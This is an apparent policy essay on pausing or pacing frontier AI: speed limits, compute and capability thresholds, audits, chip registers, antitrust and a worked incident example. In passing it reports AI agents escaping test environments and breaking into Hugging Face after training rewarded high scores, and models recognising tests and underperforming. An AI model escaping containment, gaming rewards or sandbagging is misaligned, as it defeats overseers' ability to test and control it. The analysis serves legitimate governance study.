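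A pause and a speed limit can delay progress by very different amounts. Suppose models normally improve by 12 points a year on some scale. With a six-month pause, they would gain 18 points over two years instead of 24, if progress then resumed at its old speed. With a limit that halved the rate of improvement, they would gain 12. The pause causes the greater delay during the first year, and the speed limit does after that.

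In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

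The employees asked for the ability to slow down, and left open whether and when anyone should use it. That made the statement easy to sign for people who disagreed about how urgent the danger was. The employees also identified an obstacle, since any company that slows down alone loses ground to the others, and there was no agreed way to check that they were all slowing down.

### Amodei's plan and the responses

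In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind about speed because AI was helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

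Amodei said explicitly that pacing doesn't mean halting training. His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products could violate antitrust law.
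- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

Amodei expected agreement with China to be easiest on narrow bans, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, harder on joint standards for testing models, and hardest on a speed limit for AI that improves itself, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

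Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. Altman called them a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow. He also welcomed federal safety standards, but said the company didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Musk responded favorably too. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed within hours. He had said earlier in the year that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too.

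This agreement was less substantial than it seemed. Nobody had yet accepted a specific number, and the only part a company could carry out alone, the part about evaluators, doesn't slow anything down.

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier generally. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic promised that after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law set this wait at 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November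 to January.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that self-improving AI would reach a dangerous level after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would then add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Even these figures are probably too high, because Anthropic could use the previous model for research during each wait and lose only the new model's advantage over it. Anthropic might also spend part of each wait testing the new model anyway.

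Pausing and pacing overlap. A required wait after every model is a series of short halts on one use of AI, and Pachocki's proposal for common limits is also a series of halts, each with its own condition for being lifted. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers create AI above a specified level. By that definition, a pause is an extreme form of pacing.

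Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to halt AI research and development as soon as possible while it seeks a treaty with China. The treaty could be MIRI's or the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would allow slower development under international supervision. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume development, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. This condition for lifting the pause is more realistic than scientific consensus, though people would probably disagree about when the talks had failed.

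### Drawing the line by compute

Both a pause and a speed limit on AI development have to restrict some measurable quantity. Training compute is the usual choice, but the same amount of compute produces a better model every year.

If governments had paused all training above 10²⁶ operations at the start of 2026, Anthropic could still have built most of the Claude models it released that year, judging by what Kaplan disclosed in December. Many of those models used considerably fewer operations, even counting reinforcement learning.

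The pause might still have stopped the strongest models. Replying to backslashN, a commenter named Vladimir_Nesov pointed out that Anthropic had said only "most", so Fable and Mythos may have used more. He supposed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. But he also guessed that training methods that became available in 2026 achieve the same result with about a third of the compute. If both guesses are right, a developer could now train an equally good model with about 10²⁶ operations and stay within the limit.

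A fixed threshold can also stop too many models. In April 2025, only two publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), but the compute used to train leading models had been growing four- or fivefold a year. As more companies can afford such runs, the threshold covers models that are no longer near the frontier, while better methods allow more capable models to stay below it. Officials would have to revise the threshold often, and to keep the pause at a given level of capability, they would have to lower it.

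A lower limit on training compute is harder to enforce because many more companies and universities can reach it. Training methods could improve a hundred times more under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ than under a limit of 10²⁶ before the limit became obsolete. The lower limit would also stop many developers whose models are far from the frontier. The draft's ban on research into efficient training is meant to keep the limit effective, but inspectors would find that ban the hardest part to check.

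### Cost and company size

Some proposals set their threshold in money instead of compute, as the AI Kill Switch Act does at $100 million, or combine the two. Accountants can check invoices, and a sum of money is easier to understand than 10²⁶ operations. But a capable model can cost less than $100 million to train. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of early 2025, cost a few tens of millions, according to a figure Anthropic gave Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted in Willison (2025).

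Amodei's June proposal for testing models would apply above 10²⁵ operations, but only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, according to a summary by besthub.dev. The spending threshold would cover a company with a powerful model but hardly any customers, which a revenue threshold alone would miss. Exempting smaller companies suits a testing requirement, since tests are expensive for them, but it suits a pause less well. If only large companies had to stop, researchers and investors could move to smaller ones, and the pause would have to be extended to those companies too.

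### Measuring the model itself

A limit could instead apply to what a model can do. Pachocki suggested pretraining loss as one measure. Kaplan objected, citing figures reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

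Kaplan also warns that a company could adjust its training so that a model's loss looked worse without weakening the model. If only pretraining were limited, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways.

He would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These three track the danger more closely than compute does, but developers can measure them only once they have a model to test, which is late for a pause. A developer could test unfinished versions during training and stop when one reaches the limit, but by then it would have a model just below the limit and most of what it needed to go further.

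Checking compliance with a capability limit requires access to unreleased models. Outside evaluators could run the tests, but they would also need time and skill. A model may do badly because the tester gave it poor instructions or too few tools, and a company that wanted to continue development would have little reason to point this out. The model may also recognize a test and underperform. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has crossed the limit, but a low score is weaker evidence that it hasn't.

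The same problem is more serious for the proposed bans on superintelligence. Testers can compare a model with people on particular tasks, but nobody can safely run a full test of whether it could overthrow a government. Regulators would need to choose simpler warning signs, which is presumably why Sanders and Casar included the precursor characteristics.

### Limiting AI that does AI research

Another option is to restrict the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic's 14-day wait does this for one company. A broader rule could bar AI agents from capabilities research entirely, or require people to approve each step. Developers could still train models by slower methods, and customers would lose little.

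Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Evaluators inside a company could check its records to see which models worked on which projects. Classifying the work would be harder, because an agent that fixes a slow training program may be helping both safety researchers and the team building the next model.

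In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that a company uses to make models more capable. In their example, that share falls from about two-thirds to about a fifth, and the company uses most of the freed computing power to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year, and they want governments to spend that year negotiating something more durable.

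To make this verifiable, each company would keep a database of its workloads, recording the chip-hours, chip type, model, data and kind of work for each one. The company would regularly disclose how it had divided its computing power, and an independent auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen say the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to mislabel research as something else. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra measures.

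A 6% error in accounting for a company's computing power is tolerable when enforcing a limit on its overall pace, but could allow it to evade a ban on large training runs. If a company had the equivalent of a million H100 chips and auditors couldn't account for 6% of them, those 60,000 chips could do nearly 2 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. Inspectors enforcing a strict pause would therefore have to look for individual training runs as well as check the totals.

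The evaluators also need to be independent. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly under a plan from the head of the company he sees as winning the race. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to accept evaluators. That would help, but under a voluntary arrangement a company can end the evaluators' access just when they find a problem. Evaluators also can't check a project they don't know exists.

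### Chips and buildings

To work against secret projects, a pause would need to start with the hardware. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, argues that governments can stop AI but need to target the chips. Only a few companies can manufacture the most advanced chips, so governments could record each one as it left the factory and require its owner to report every sale or move. This would create something like the aircraft register that lets the FAA ground one model and leave the others flying.

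A register of chips wouldn't show what each chip was doing. Inspectors could combine it with visits and electricity records. They could also use devices that monitor connections between chips, since large training runs need many chips to exchange data quickly. Another option would be to require owners to switch chips off, which is easier to verify than a promise to use them only for permitted work. The hardest part would be finding chips sold before the register existed. A ban on new sales would leave those chips in use and give smugglers a stronger reason to move them to countries outside the agreement.

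Buildings are the easiest thing to check. A large data center takes months to build, needs a big power connection and is visible in satellite images. Under the Data Center Moratorium Act, the energy secretary could demand documents, inspect sites and refuse future permits to companies that didn't comply. Inspectors would still have to go inside to catch an upgrade, because a company can replace old chips with better ones without changing the outside of the building.

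The bill would also require quarterly public reports on each data center's energy, water, noise and wages, among other things, but not on the models that companies train there. A government could therefore enforce the construction halt almost perfectly and still not know whether anyone was about to finish a much more powerful model.

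## Which scope of halt fits which AI risk?

People who disagree about how much AI to halt often disagree about what is wrong with it. David Sacks, who now chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, treats AI models as products whose makers should answer for any harm. Amodei thinks the whole industry is moving too fast. Sanders and Casar want to ban AI with a level of ability that they think nobody could control. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate on pausing AI, quotes participant David Manheim, who concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. People who expected AI to turn out safe opposed a pause. Better evidence about the danger could therefore change some people's minds about how much AI to halt.

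### Three kinds of hazard

A model defect is a fault in one model or in the safeguards around it. One example is Grok's image editor, which let people make sexualized pictures of real women and children.

A shared weakness appears in several models because their developers trained them in similar ways. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may have had one this summer, since both companies partly blamed reinforcement learning for their incidents. In September Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it.

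A capability hazard comes from what models can do or how fast they improve, regardless of who builds them. A model that could design a pandemic virus would be dangerous in the wrong hands even if it worked as its developer intended. Fast improvement is dangerous because a company may train its next model before anyone understands the last one. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Such a swarm would have to be more capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it would not have to behave any worse than they did.

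One incident can involve all three hazards. At OpenAI, a particular test environment failed to contain the agents, training had taught them to pursue a high score, and they were skilled enough to break into other companies' systems.

### Which halt fits

| | Model defect | Shared weakness | Capability hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product-level suspension | Fits | Too narrow, as users can switch to a model with the same weakness | Too narrow, as a competitor can reach the same level |
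| Class-wide halt | Too wide | Fits, if officials know which models are affected | Usually too narrow, as developers can reach the level by another method |
| Industry-wide halt | Far too wide | Wider than necessary, but a possible stopgap | Fits, if countries can enforce it |

A class-wide halt is difficult to define for AI. The FAA can look up which aircraft share a design, but no official has a list of how developers trained each model, and developers guard their methods from competitors. Officials who can't tell which models share a weakness may have to halt every model that might have it, as health officials did with romaine lettuce, and lift the halt for each model when its developer shows that it is unaffected.

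A dangerous capability is harder for a developer to remove than a defect, because a model's ability to design viruses, for example, may be inseparable from its ability to design medicines. A halt could end once defenses had improved or researchers had better ways to control such a model. If the only danger is that progress is too fast, a limit on its pace may be enough.

### The case for narrow halts

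Investigators can usually say more about one model than about an industry, because they can read the records of what the model did, rerun it under the same conditions and test a repair. An industry-wide pause depends much more on forecasts about models that nobody has built, and those forecasts are harder to check and easier to dispute in court.

A narrow halt also takes away fewer of AI's benefits. Brookings objected in 2023 that a national moratorium would delay benefits in drug development, medical diagnosis, education and access to legal services. When the government stopped Fable 5, customers could still use Anthropic's older models or switch to a competitor. An industry-wide pause that left existing models running would also take little from customers at first, but they would go without any improvements until it ended.

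The developer of a faulty model has a strong reason to repair it and may do so quickly. Anthropic trained its new classifier within 18 days. But repairs can fail, as when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment again in September. Product-level suspensions work best when someone other than the developer checks the repair.

A narrow halt is also less likely to push work abroad. If one American model disappears, most of its users will probably choose another American model. In the 2023 debate, AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed a pause and predicted that a wide one would send the least safety-conscious researchers to countries without a pause. Some might not have to move, because they could work remotely.

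Sacks prefers an even narrower approach, in which each company decides for itself. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he answered the two companies by saying the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He thinks market pressure already disciplines companies, as does product liability, which makes them pay for harm their products cause. He has also said that fear of AI is "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

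Liability gives a company a good reason to avoid ordinary harm. It works less well for a disaster that would cost more than the company could pay, and not at all for one that left nobody to sue. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants to keep liability but thinks it can't ensure safety alone.

### The case for a wide halt

Competitors keep working when one company stops. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a better way to decide what to do. Such a pause could even make people less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would slow down only if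 it knew the other wouldn't take advantage.

The models that replace a suspended one may also be just as dangerous. If a government suspends a model that can help people make biological weapons, and three competitors are a few months from building models with the same ability, the suspension delays the danger by a few months at most.

A halt triggered by an incident may also come too late. If the first serious incident is an epidemic, or an AI that has copied itself onto computers around the world, officials can't undo it by suspending the model. This is the best argument for acting before there is evidence against any particular model.

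Nate Soares of MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, thinks that the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* understated this danger. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes him as saying that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it in this way. The comparison works for the severity of the risk but less well for the scope of the halt, because closing one bridge is a product-level suspension and drivers can take another. An AI pause is more like stopping work on every new bridge, which might still be right if all the engineers were using the same untested design.

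Several employees of AI companies endorsed one of the widest proposals, Sanders and Casar's bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. Employees know more than outsiders about how current models behave, but they too are guessing about models that don't exist yet.

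### China and other rivals

Opponents of a pause, including Amodei, say it would bind only the countries that adopt it. In his November essay, he wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. His other reasons for rejecting a pause are that AI has great benefits and that he thinks companies can build it safely, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

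Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the employees' statement, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, since other countries would follow. The two governments have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would be useful after an accident but could not be used to verify that anyone has stopped training.

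A country could also pause alone for a while if it were ahead. In the 2023 debate, supporters of a "surgical" pause proposed stopping just before AI became dangerous, for slightly less time than rivals needed to catch up. But nobody knows exactly how far ahead the leading country is or when AI will become dangerous. If the United States is only a few months ahead, as the best published Chinese models suggest, it could pause alone only briefly.

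The objection is therefore strong against a long national pause and much weaker against an agreement that both countries can verify. Even without an agreement, the objection is limited if the hazard is a model that nobody can control, because Americans would gain little by building it first.

### Stockpiled computing

A pause on training doesn't stop companies from buying chips or thinking of better methods. When the pause ends, they can use everything they have saved up at once, which researchers call a compute overhang. This worries both supporters and opponents of a pause, because gradual progress gives people a chance to find problems in weaker models first.

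If the computing available for the largest training run grows fourfold a year, close to the recent rate, the first new model after a two-year pause could use 16 times as much as the last one. Nobody would have tested models trained with amounts in between.

Governments could prevent the jump by lifting the pause in stages. They might let developers use four times as much computing, test the resulting models, and then allow the next increase a year later. On that schedule developers would never make up the two lost years. Supporters of a pause would probably welcome that, but companies with idle chips would press for larger increases.

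A halt on new data centers would address the overhang more directly. So would a pause that made chips less profitable, although companies would still want them for running existing models. Neither would stop researchers from saving up ideas, so the first models after a pause would probably improve faster than usual even if nobody had bought any chips during it.

### Open-weight models

A pause can't remove a dangerous ability from models whose weights are already published. Anyone with a copy of the weights can keep using and modifying the model during the pause, and some would add safeguards while others would remove them.

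An industry-wide halt could stop developers from publishing stronger models, which suspending a single closed model can't do. It would have to begin well before models reached the dangerous level, because people can improve a published model with further training and by letting it reason for longer. If the halt applied only to training above a compute threshold, much of this work would use too little compute to be covered.

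### Pauses that never end

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, warned that a pause might last far longer than its supporters intended. He cited supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as those on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering. He thought an indefinite pause would either collapse, releasing the overhang, or need increasingly harsh international pressure to survive. Brookings predicted that even a six-month moratorium would end in a dispute over whether to extend, lift or replace it that would make it hard for companies to plan.

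Manheim replied that people were unlikely to keep a policy that everyone agreed had become irrelevant. Most participants also thought a pause would have to be temporary, because training keeps getting cheaper and eventually too many people will be able to do it for anyone to stop them all.

Barnett's worry seems justified. The US pause on gain-of-function research lasted more than three years instead of less than one, and none of the reactors in Germany's three-month moratorium ever restarted. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by making a pause expire unless they voted to renew it. But an automatic expiry could end the pause while a severe hazard was still unsolved.

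Much depends on how much harm a very long pause would do. *Pause For Thought* estimates about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world, and at least a 50% chance that, without AI, engineered disease or social decline would ruin civilization within a century. It therefore supports short, carefully designed pauses but not an indefinite one. Both numbers are guesses, and someone who reversed them would reach a different conclusion.

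### Benefit to incumbents

A pause could protect the companies that already lead. They could keep selling their existing models without paying to train better ones, while newcomers would have no chance to overtake them. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

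Quintin Pope, who also took part in the 2023 debate, thought the greatest danger from AI was that it would concentrate power in the hands of dictators or corporations. He thought rules that favored a few supposedly safer companies would increase that danger.

Supporters of a pause can reply that a limit at the frontier stops the leaders first. Smaller developers could continue until they reached the same limit, which would narrow the gap. Also, not every large company wants a slowdown. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has opposed a coordinated one, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

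The incumbents' interest is a good reason not to let them set the limit or decide when to lift it. But it isn't evidence that the danger is false, because a company can profit from a policy that is also a good idea. A pause imposed by law, with independent evaluators, would be much less open to this objection than one the companies negotiated among themselves.

### Coordinated pausing

The proposal by Alaga and Schuett, *Coordinated pausing* (2023), falls between suspending one model and pausing the industry. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes five steps:

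1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop the same kinds of work on similar models.
4. The developers analyze the dangerous capability and put safety measures in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets certain safety thresholds.

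The scheme stops comparable work without stopping AI development as a whole, and it can start without a disaster. Developers also have less reason to hide a failure, because their competitors would have to pause comparable work too.

But the word "similar" is hard to apply. Two models may share a dangerous ability even though their developers trained them differently, so a halt defined by training method could miss one of them. If "similar" means similar in ability, the halt would soon cover most frontier models. Developers might also have to reveal details of their training to find out whether their models are similar. A company that had fallen behind would have a reason to report a doubtful failure, since the resulting halt could stop the leaders.

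A test for dangerous capabilities may also miss dangerous behavior. OpenAI's agents alarmed people by breaking out of a test, not by their scores on it. A modern version of the scheme should therefore count serious incidents as well as failed tests.

### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But when competitors agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the agreement without considering its justification, because such agreements are almost always harmful. A promise between AI companies to stop developing and releasing models could look like an agreement to limit output.

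Alaga and Schuett offered four versions of their scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each:

- Voluntary pausing. Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. The risk is low because nobody has agreed to anything.
- A pausing agreement. Developers sign a contract to have their models tested, to tell each other about failures and to pause. The risk is high.
- A mutual auditor. Each developer makes its own contract with the same outside auditor, who tests all the models and tells everyone when one fails. This is easier to defend, especially if the tests are objective, but one company's failure still limits another's output.
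- A legal requirement. Developers pause because the law tells them to, which doesn't violate antitrust law.

Companies could make a pause work by promising to stop, notifying each other, checking compliance and punishing anyone who cheats. These steps are also legally dangerous because they create evidence of an agreement.

Saying that the pause is for safety may not protect it from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the actual loss.

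That litigation began on September 18, 2026, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. The complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

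An agreement may be hard to prove. The executives publicly endorsed an idea but hadn't accepted any particular limit, and Felstead notes that courts don't treat companies as conspirators merely because they respond to each other's behavior. A signed agreement to pause would be far easier to challenge.

Most of the antitrust specialists on a panel surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed solving this with an exemption, but wanted the authorities to explain what companies may do. A company could also ask the Justice Department to state in a letter whether it would challenge a specific plan. The department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors. Guidance would help, but it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

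Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. Such a law would also prevent a company from leaving the scheme when it became inconvenient. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon, so for now the mutual auditor looks like the most practical option, preferably with the Justice Department's advance approval.

### A worked example

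Suppose an unreleased model at a developer called Northgate escapes from a sealed test, reaches the internet and disables a hospital's computers for a day. The company, the hospital and the numbers below are invented.

Northgate should immediately stop every running copy of the model and any newer models built from it. It doesn't need an explanation before doing this, and the halt would cause little disruption because no customers use the model. Northgate should also keep the model and its records, because deleting the model would destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

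The next step is to find out whether other models would do the same. AI investigators have an advantage over drug regulators because they can rebuild the test in a better-sealed environment and run other companies' models through it hundreds of times without putting patients at risk. If the developers cooperate, that might take days.

Suppose officials start with a 10% probability that the cause is a training method Northgate shares with two competitors. The method uses a program that rewards the model for completing long tasks and doesn't check how it did so. Officials estimate that a shared weakness would do 300 units of harm a month and that stopping the method everywhere would do 60. Under the simple rule, they should widen the halt if the probability is above 20%, so at first they stop only Northgate's model.

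Both competitors' models then escape in the rebuilt test, while a model of similar ability trained without the method doesn't. Officials think this result had a 60% chance if the method is to blame and a 5% chance if it isn't. The probability of a shared weakness therefore rises from 10% to about 57%, so a class-wide halt is now justified.

The evidence would instead point to a capability hazard if every model above a certain capability level escaped its test environment, however it was trained, while weaker models trained by the suspect method did not. Changing the method probably wouldn't help in that case. If no available test environment can hold models at that level, developers can't safely study stronger ones either, and officials should halt all training beyond that level.

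| Finding | What should stop | What can continue | What should end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Northgate's model escapes, because of an error in one of its training tasks | That model and any built from it | Northgate's other models and all competitors | Northgate removes the error, retrains the model and passes outside tests |
| Models trained by the same method escape | Use of that method at every frontier developer, and the affected models' internet access | Other training methods, and models that pass the test | Each developer changes its method and passes the same tests |
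| All models above a certain level escape, whatever the method | All training beyond that level | Existing models below it, and safety research | Test environments hold the strongest existing models, and the limit then rises one step at a time |

The tests would need support from other safeguards. If a repaired model completes 300 runs without escaping, the true escape rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company that gave the model 1,000 such tasks a day would see about ten escapes a day. The model might also recognize the test and behave better than usual. Before any halt ends, outside evaluators should therefore check both that the developer has made escapes less likely and that it can detect and stop one.

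Investigators might also fail to reproduce the escape, even with Northgate's own model. That would be weak grounds for halting other companies, but Northgate couldn't show that it had fixed the fault without first finding it. It should abandon the model and start again from an earlier version, which is cheaper for a company that hasn't released the abandoned model.

The real breach at Hugging Face most resembled the second finding. Two developers partly blamed the same kind of training, and incidents had occurred elsewhere. Mowshowitz argued at the time that OpenAI might need to halt and that Anthropic and others should check whether they needed to as well. A two-week halt on this training at every frontier developer, limited to agents with any route to the internet, would have been easy to defend and would have given the others time to run the same tests. The evidence for stopping all frontier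 training was weaker, because nobody had shown that models trained in other ways would behave as badly.
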